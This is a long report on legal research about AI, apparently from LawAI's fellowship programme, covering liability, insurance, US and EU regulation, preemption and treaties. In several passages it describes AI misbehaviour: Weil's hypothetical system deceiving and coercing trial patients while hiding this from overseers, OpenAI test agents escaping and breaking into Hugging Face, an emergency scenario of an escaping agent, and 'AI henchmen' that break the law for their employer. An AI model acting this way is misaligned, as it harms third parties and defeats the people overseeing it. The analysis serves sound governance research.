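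Insurance also depends on liability. A company that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy liability cover, and its insurer expects few claims. Weil and Arnold (2025) made a similar point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written to a state advisory group whose draft had suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear their costs. Mackenzie Arnold directs LawAI's US policy work.

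Punitive damages for near misses would make the developer pay before a catastrophe, while it still can. A near miss is an accident that did limited harm but could easily have been far worse. Suppose the developer's model also has a one-in-five chance of causing a near miss, which the same precaution would prevent. If the developer expects to pay $500 million in punitive damages for the near miss, its expected cost is $100 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But if the chance is below one in ten, the award would have to exceed $1 billion to have the same effect, and the developer couldn't pay it.

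### Weil's case for liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main tool of AI governance. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil thinks the central problem is that AI developers gain from taking risks that mostly threaten other people. Economists usually recommend making people pay for the harm they cause others. A tax can do this for carbon emissions, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood. Nobody can put a similar price on a decision in an AI laboratory, but once an AI system has hurt someone, a court can often trace the harm to the system and its developer.

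Weil proposes strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. He admits that the insurance requirement is partly advance regulation.

He explains the damages with an imagined clinical trial. An AI system recruits 100 patients by deception and coercion and hides this from the people in charge. Each patient suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. The punitive damages equal that expected harm, so each patient would receive another $20 million. But a developer that thought such a lawsuit unlikely would expect to pay much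 less than $2 billion, so a court would have to set the award higher to deter it fully.

An award 200 times the size of the compensation would also face serious legal obstacles. Weil points out that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike high multiples of the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. Dropping the malice requirement is realistic, but the size of the award is a harder problem because the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. A statute might give developers fairer warning of large awards, but it can't remove a constitutional limit.

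Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it encourages companies to research safety. No one yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A negligence rule requires developers to follow established precautions, and a regulator can require the same ones, but neither gives a company much reason to look for better methods. Under strict liability, a company that finds a better method keeps the money it saves on accidents. Weil adds that a jury can know more than a regulator about a system's dangers, because the jury has seen how the system failed.

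Ketan Ramakrishnan has since defended negligence, with some qualifications, as a way to govern the companies that build general-purpose models, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a careful developer causes an accident. Negligence leaves the victims to bear their own losses, while strict liability makes the developer pay, which is fairer to the victims but could discourage a useful product. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits of AI directly, instead of letting developers impose its risks on others.

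Weil also acknowledges limits to liability. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that companies will invest too little in safety research even if they pay for their own accidents, because the research is a public good that rivals can copy. Near-miss damages fail if no smaller accidents come before the catastrophe. The arithmetic above suggests that this is a serious limitation, since a developer with few assets needs near misses to be quite common. Strict rules in one country may also push developers to move to another, where the first country's courts can't easily collect a judgment.

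### Objections to relying on liability

A victim may not be able to prove that an AI system caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that if a criminal uses AI to find a weakness in a company's software and write an attack, neither the company nor its insurer may ever learn that AI was involved. In other cases the role of AI is known, but a company's part in the harm is too remote for any court to make it pay. Weil gives the example of a company that releases a model openly and helps its rivals catch up, after which a competitor rushes out a dangerous system.

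Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't identify which company had made it. California's supreme court allowed them to claim from manufacturers according to market share. The insurance memo suggests this as a plausible template for AI.

The comparison with DES is weak because every manufacturer sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in how dangerous they are. Dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless developer's model.

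Insurers may also be unable to do what Weil needs, which is to charge developers less for taking precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on cyberattack insurance, where insurers lacked data on incidents and couldn't judge how well their customers protected themselves. Most relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers gained little by improving their security. These insurers resemble the one in the illustrative example that charges the same premium whether or not the developer takes the precaution.

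The largest losses are also hard to insure privately, because insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming at once, and thousands of businesses may use the same AI model and suffer from the same fault. A faulty software update in 2024 affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a report cited in the insurance memo. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge each a compulsory fee based on its risk, which surveys of experts would help to set. This would avoid the limits of private insurance, but how well the fee encouraged developers to reduce risk would depend on the accuracy of the experts' estimates.

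Weil accepts that courts are slow and that AI changes within months. He wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, because developers respond to the liability they expect. His plan is good in principle, but it depends on legislation that may never pass.

Liability is weakest where governments use AI themselves, including for national security. Many governments are immune from lawsuits over much of what they do, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the cost of damages, as Weil acknowledges. US law also protects some military contractors that build equipment to the government's specifications. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its effect. Weil suggests that AI agents designed to obey the law may be needed to restrain government use.

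### What legislatures and courts had done by late 2026

California's legislature turned from liability to reporting after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that focused on liability, in 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They support the shift to reporting because incident reports would give insurers and regulators data they lack. The cap applies only to penalties under the statute, and injured people can still sue for damages under ordinary tort law.

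Another California law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

By mid-2026, the United States had a patchwork of state laws on AI liability but no national law, as The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* describes. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes. European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product.

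American courts have begun to hear such cases but have settled little. Abungu cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal decision of May 2025, as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior uses the complaint to test her proposed duty. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, as PPC Land reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

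Two further lawsuits concern an attack in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September under California's computer crime law and asked for a court order to prevent another attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The nonprofit relies on the new ban on blaming an autonomous AI. But its claim also requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", and the ban doesn't obviously establish what the company knew.

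California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Abungu recommends this broad view of foreseeability for negligence cases, although the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices.

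The Hugging Face attack looks much like the near misses Weil had in mind, since the agents did limited damage in a way that suggested they could do far more. But the state is asking for civil penalties and court orders, not damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened. Even if California wins, the case won't show whether a court would award such damages.

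## What do fellows research about AI regulation in the United States and the European Union?

Regulation consists mostly of ex ante rules, which set duties before harm occurs, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it. Liability is an ex post rule, which imposes consequences afterward. For example, a court can hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack only after it has happened. The United States has no general federal statute on AI, so fellows who study regulation there often ask which powers agencies already have and what new law a legislature could make. Fellows who study EU regulation mostly ask what the AI Act means.

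### What US agencies may already do

A US agency has only the powers Congress has given it. LawAI's US team therefore studies what authority regulators already have to make rules, gather information, check compliance and enforce the law, and then what new authority would help them. Identifying existing authority means reading statutes and regulations one at a time.

Alexandra Jumper, a 2025 fellow on the US track, helped write *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a paper on the US government's hiring powers. Jumper's co-authors were Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI's permanent staff and four people from IAPS and ERA, according to O'Brien, Williams and colleagues.

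The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines ways for the federal government to borrow AI specialists in an emergency. The government would need them within days or weeks, but most work elsewhere, and hiring them usually takes months. Keeping hundreds permanently on the payroll would cost too much, and their knowledge would quickly become outdated. The report outlines seven possible emergencies, including one in which an AI agent escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. The attack on Hugging Face the following July was a limited version of this scenario.

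Three existing legal powers look most useful. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and similar bodies. A second power lets agencies appoint outside experts and consultants. The third, Schedule A, is a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process.

| Power | Whom an agency can hire | Who pays | Limits on the work | Time to hire |
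|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their job | Agency and employer agree on a split | No supervising federal staff; two years, renewable once | Usually three to six months |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the expert waives pay | No work that regular employees do; no covering for staff shortages | Can be short, but internal reviews cause delay |
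| Schedule A | Mostly anyone, depending on the category | Agency, on the federal pay scale | Varies; posts for a "critical hiring need" last 30 days, renewable once | Usually weeks or months |

An agency can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to borrow an engineer from Anthropic or Google, because the Act excludes for-profit companies. It could appoint the engineer as an unpaid consultant, and the company could keep paying the engineer's salary, because the ban on outside pay for government work exempts unpaid consultants. But the consultant couldn't do work that the agency's own employees do. If the agency already has a small team testing AI models, its lawyers might refuse to let the consultant join in the testing, which is probably where the agency most needs help.

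Appointing a specialist quickly may not help if they have no security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and higher levels can take more than a year. Often only US citizens can get one, although non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Specialists who own shares in an AI company may also break conflict-of-interest rules.

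The report makes six recommendations:

- Agencies should list the AI security expertise they already have.
- The government should set up a national reserve of specialists whom it has vetted in advance.
- Agencies should use contracts that let them call on outside experts at once.
- Congress or the government's personnel office should create a new hiring power for AI emergencies.
- Agencies should speed up security clearances and reconsider how they treat past drug use.
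- Agencies should employ recruiters who can judge technical skill.

The legal analysis is most useful on the fourth. Opening the IPA to private companies would require an act of Congress, but the personnel office can add a category to Schedule A without one. An administration that wanted to act quickly would therefore start with Schedule A. Only the reserve would deal with most of the obstacles together, because its members would already have clearances when the emergency began. According to the report, none of the other five is likely to be enough alone.

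A presidential memorandum has since ordered the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. The reserve is close to the report's second recommendation, but it isn't good evidence of the report's influence because the idea was already familiar, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* indicates.

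### Trade secrets and transparency rules

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow on the Legal Frontiers track, examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make AI developers publish their safety protocols. These documents explain how a company tests for catastrophic risks and manages them. All four bills allowed developers to redact trade secrets before publication.

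A trade secret is information that a company keeps confidential and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The definition easily covers a method of testing AI models. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy if they knew the basic idea. The developer could black out the whole description and still comply with the law, leaving the public no way to judge whether the test was any good. A developer could also black out material that isn't really a trade secret, since none of the bills had a procedure for challenging it.

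The article's less obvious argument concerns future laws. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property, and trade secrets can count as property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data would be a taking only where the agency had promised secrecy, because Monsanto had reasonably relied on that promise. Hattingh slightly overstates the ruling by writing that the Court struck down part of the law. The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation.

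Some lower courts have protected companies that received no promise of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. If states now let AI developers black out any trade secret, developers may later argue that they relied on this protection. A state that wanted stricter disclosure in 2030 could then have to compensate developers or lose in court.

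Hattingh proposes two changes. A developer could not withhold a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general could also review a developer's redactions, hear its reasons and order a fuller version. Both changes are sensible, and regulators of hazardous chemicals already have a similar power of review. But developers would still decide what goes into a protocol, as Hattingh acknowledges. A developer barred from blacking out its new test might describe it vaguely instead, and the bills would need more precise requirements to prevent that.

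The two most prominent statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not include the main proposal. Both exempt trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. This commentary, written after the fellowship, is about another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and makes no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 under the Takings Clause and the First Amendment.

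Hattingh expected the takings claim to struggle. A company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries at that level of detail. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding the takings claim too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). xAI appealed (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*), and the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency in the appeal on 22 July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The ruling is consistent with Hattingh's forecast, but it does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

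### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

Everything fellows write about state AI laws is affected by preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because Congress can make even a well-drafted state law unenforceable. In 2025 Congress came close to blocking most state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most of them for ten years, and the Senate's version made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding (Inside Global Tech, *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

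Supporters of a ban on state AI regulation put it in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas opponents can usually block other bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. But under the Byrd Rule, a provision whose effect on spending is merely incidental can stay in a budget bill only if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that does concern spending. In a commentary on the House version, LawAI argued that a ten-year ban on state regulation could hardly be a necessary condition of giving the Department of Commerce $500 million for its own computer systems.

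The Senate's version was harder to attack because Congress often attaches conditions to grants, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, cleared the revised text in June. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two members of LawAI's permanent staff, compared two subsections of the bill and found a problem. One applied the condition only to $500 million of new broadband money. The other let the Department of Commerce withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted a few million dollars of the new money and later enforced an AI law could therefore lose its share of the $42.45 billion already awarded.

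The bill also provided that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, without reserving enforcement of the ban to the department. Courts had read similar words in a 1978 airline law as allowing airlines to sue states, so an AI company could probably have sued too, or used the moratorium as a defence when a state sued it. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argue in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that giving companies this right broke the Byrd Rule because, although a state's promise not to enforce its laws can be a condition of a grant, a right for companies that have no part in the grant can't be a necessary condition of it.

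The drafters could easily have fixed both problems by limiting the penalty to the new money and making withdrawal of that money the only remedy. The analysis therefore gave senators grounds to object to this text, but it didn't show that Congress could never pass a moratorium this way. On 29 June the drafters shortened the ban from ten years to five but left both problems in place, according to Arnold and Bullock. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had many political reasons for that vote, so it is unclear how much the legal argument mattered.

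*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that November. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

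This objection is clearly right about the executive order. A president can order lawsuits, but only the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises can displace state law. The FTC's theory is more arguable because it relies on an existing statute, and a court would have to decide whether that statute conflicts with a given state law. However, pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits against it by xAI and the Justice Department, although the state may also have had its own reasons.

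Only Congress can settle the matter generally, and it hadn't done so by the end of November 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers would have had to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, among other duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills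 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

In the latest proposal, on 19 November, Trahan called for a different type of preemption, "floor preemption", under which states could demand more than federal law but not less. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely there than a ban on stricter state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had earlier suggested another compromise, in which Congress would preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time and adopt real federal rules in exchange.

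### Compute thresholds

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done so by the computing power, or compute, used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. LawAI's US team favours studying compute because officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it more easily than data or algorithms, and because few companies make the necessary chips. LawAI's publications include *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), co-written by its director, Christoph Winter.

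The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, ten times as many. The European Commission also treats training above 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. That figure comes from guidelines of July 2025, which are not legally binding but explain how the Commission will apply the EU AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI guidelines* (2025).

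A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in the main stage of training by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the EU threshold. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to refine the model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The developer's duties in Europe may thus depend on whether the refining counts. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, it does, as does computation used to generate artificial training data. The model would still be far below the Californian threshold.

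Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. They are also crude, because developers get the same abilities from less compute as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover. A developer might also stay below the threshold by dividing the work between several companies or copying the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one. The EU has the better legal design because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

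### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Chapter V of the AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, these are models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market.

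Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* summarises the basic duties of GPAI model providers. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. A model falls into this class if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the systemic risks,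 report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice for GPAI models turns them into detailed commitments. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, published the code in July 2025. Winter was among those who advised on its safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other providers have to show compliance in their own way.

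The duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and models that were already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

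Lawmakers amended the AI Act shortly before these powers began, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 51* marks the changes in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The basic rule still classifies a model by its high-impact capabilities. But commentaries and websites from 2025 may be out of date, so a researcher has to check the current wording of each article.

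### How a fellow interprets one provision

LawAI's largest project in EU law is the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which it began publishing with the University of Cambridge in 2026. Legal commentaries are common in continental Europe. They explain a statute article by article, and lawyers and officials consult them when the statute is unclear. Winter, the commentary's general editor, argued in LawAI's announcement that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

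About a dozen outside contributors and a team of LawAI editors worked on the commentary. Fellows also took part, and one EU Law fellow from 2025 said its thorough review process improved their reasoning and writing. The work suits a ten-week fellowship because a single provision can be difficult enough to take all ten weeks.

A fellow might explain how a provider can rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. For example, a company might have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations that performs well below the best models on the market. The company asks the Commission not to classify the model as one with systemic risk.

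The fellow starts with Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act, which lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

The AI Act's recitals are not binding on their own, but EU courts use them to resolve ambiguities in the articles. Recital 112 largely repeats Article 52(2), so it doesn't help the company much. Under Recital 111, the Commission should adjust the threshold as technology changes. This suggests that if too many ordinary models exceed the threshold, the Commission should raise it for everyone instead of making exceptions.

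EU courts also consider a provision's purpose. Chapter V imposes its heaviest duties on the models most likely to cause widespread harm, and applying them to a mediocre model would waste the provider's money and the regulator's time. But the threshold is useful largely because it is quick to apply, and it would lose that advantage if every provider could start a long argument about its model's abilities.

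There are two plausible readings. On the first, the company only has to prove that its model is well behind the best models. Such a model has no high-impact capabilities, so by definition it can't present a risk specific to them. On the second, being behind is not enough, because every model eventually falls behind. The company would have to identify something unusual about its model that makes it safe, such as being good at only a narrow range of tasks.

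The first reading follows the definitions more closely and is probably correct. But the word "exceptionally" must have some effect, so the Commission can reasonably demand strong evidence and refuse to rely on a few poor test scores. It is also unclear whether "the most advanced models" means those available when the company released its model or when the Commission decides. Using the later date would free more models from the rules each year. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category rather than removing it. This case supports that view, since a model could leave the category without anyone changing it.

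A provider that wins an exemption keeps only the basic duties. Otherwise, it must also test its model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, or face a possible fine. A mistaken exemption could also harm the public, because a model well behind the best may still be good enough to help with a cyberattack. The provider needs to get its case right early, because once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment and must have new reasons, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

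### How the American and European tasks differ

A fellow writing for the commentary has to cover a provision's difficult points even if they don't lead to an interesting proposal, while one working on American law can choose a gap and suggest how to fill it, as Hattingh did. LawAI's two summer programmes reflect this difference, as US fellows have considerable discretion over what they produce, but the call for EU Law fellows ties the type of output to the team's priorities and the fellow's existing expertise.

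The research is also judged differently in the two jurisdictions. The Commission or a court may adopt or reject a fellow's reading of Article 52. A proposed hiring power may fail in Congress for reasons unrelated to its quality, so a fellow in Washington needs to know which changes an agency could make without Congress.

Research on US regulation also involves interpreting existing law. Most of the legal work in *Building AI Surge Capacity* is reading existing regulations, and Hattingh's argument depends on an interpretation of old cases. In Europe, LawAI's *Research* lists a project on a German institute for AI safety and security, in addition to one on the AI Act. A fellow who joins the German project may have to work out which powers such an institute would need, much as a fellow in Washington does for a federal agency.

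## What do fellows research about international law and AI agents that obey the law?

Some legal researchers study what governments could promise one another about AI, because an American or European statute has little effect on a model trained and used in a country with no such law. If that model helps someone attack computer networks, other countries may suffer most of the damage. Other researchers ask whether developers could build AI agents that refuse to break the law. LawAI's permanent staff and affiliates, some of them former fellows, have written the main works on both subjects. Fellows on the Legal Frontiers track have mostly contributed to research on agents.

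### How treaties bind states

Binding duties in international law come from treaties, custom and general principles of law, since no world legislature can impose rules on states. A treaty binds only the states that have chosen to join it, and often no court has the power to judge a state that breaks it. The other parties can protest, retaliate or leave, but first they have to find out about the breach.

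Checking whether states comply with an agreement is harder for AI than for most weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but anyone with access to a model file can copy it, and a data centre training a military model looks much the same from outside as one training a medical model. Counting computing power helps as long as the best models need a few very large data centres. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, doubt that this will last, because developers have learned to spread training across sites and to get more ability from less centralised computing. They note that people generally respect licensing rules for driving and hunting, although governments can't easily stop unlicensed drivers and hunters in advance. But states, unlike drivers and hunters, don't live under a police force and courts.

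### A framework convention for AI

A framework convention lets states agree on the general aim first and the details later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on particular chemicals.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who were both fellows in 2021, have proposed a treaty of this type for AI. They wrote the proposal after their fellowships, when Maas was on LawAI's staff and Villalobos was a research affiliate. According to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), a framework convention normally sets out objectives, commits states to broad duties, and creates permanent bodies, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat, to negotiate later agreements, or protocols. The duties bind states as soon as the convention takes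 effect, even before any protocol makes them precise.

The alternative to a framework convention is a series of separate treaties, each with detailed rules on one problem, such as autonomous weapons. A framework convention is easier to conclude when governments distrust one another, because they commit to less at the start. It also gives every member a seat in later negotiations, so powerful states can't simply choose new partners for each issue. Villalobos and Maas expect that most AI agreements would otherwise form among small groups of like-minded states.

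The weakness of a framework convention is that states may never agree on the details. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many such conventions have been ineffective, and they recommend a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but include specific duties, and ways to enforce them, on issues where states already agree. Their example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated the transport of waste in detail and left liability for a protocol. It also illustrates the risk, because states adopted the liability protocol in 1999 and 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

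Under a hybrid AI treaty, states might agree at once to tell each other about serious AI accidents and leave limits on training to later protocols. They would then have at least one useful rule if the later talks failed. But states agree most easily on duties that burden them little, so the most important restrictions would probably end up in the protocols, which members can decline to join. The hybrid is better than a purely general convention, but it doesn't remove the disagreement that makes a treaty difficult.

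The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The think tank GPPi (2026) calls it an important but imperfect move from voluntary principles towards enforceable global standards. Villalobos and Maas are more critical, finding that it pays less attention to risks from the most advanced models, mostly repeats duties that states already had, and makes exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a system's release. Most of the dangers that LawAI's researchers worry about fall under at least one of these exceptions.

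Membership is another problem. The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Countries that had little say in a treaty are often reluctant to sign it. Brazil joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime only in 2022, and India still had not joined in 2024, partly because neither had helped to write it. New members also need the unanimous consent of the existing ones. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a separate treaty that is open to all states.

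### From international institutions to AI agents

Treaties have become less prominent in LawAI's Legal Frontiers programme. In its 2025 call for fellows, LawAI listed the programme's subjects as "AI Agents and the Rule of Law" and "International Regulatory Institutions". The subjects for 2027 are law-following AI and automated governance.

LawAI doesn't explain the change in the 2027 call. The team aims to develop a subject until other researchers can continue it, then start on a new one, so it may consider its work on institutions mature. It may also have decided that agents were more urgent. Fellows can still suggest other topics that clearly connect to the team's priorities, but an applicant who wants to write about treaties now has to show that connection.

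Automated governance concerns the use of AI by governments and in the legal system. The 2025 list by O'Keefe and colleagues includes many of the likely questions on this topic. They asked which legal tasks should never be automated, and whether a legislature could close loopholes as fast as AI systems find them without evading the constitutional limits that make lawmaking slow. They also asked whether rules on who may practise law would stop citizens from using cheap AI lawyers to defend themselves against the state.

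### The case for law-following AI

A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The term also covers the proposal that governments require this design in some settings. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, is the main source. Its four authors include LawAI's director of research, Cullen O'Keefe, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, so this too is staff work.

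The article contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and obey the law only when that benefits the employer. Suppose a company tells its agent to find out what a competitor will bid for a contract. A law-following agent would search only public records. A henchman would also break into the competitor's email if the likely gain to the company exceeded the likely penalty. Henchmen can be cautious, just as a drug smuggler has good reason to obey the speed limit, but they will break the law whenever they expect their employer to get away with it.

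The competitor could sue the company, but only after the break-in and only if it discovered what had happened. If the company had intended only a search of public records, blaming it fully for the agent's crime would also seem unfair. A law-following agent would instead prevent the harm. The paper recommends both liability and law-following agents, because a company that expects to pay for its agents' crimes has more reason to buy agents that don't commit them.

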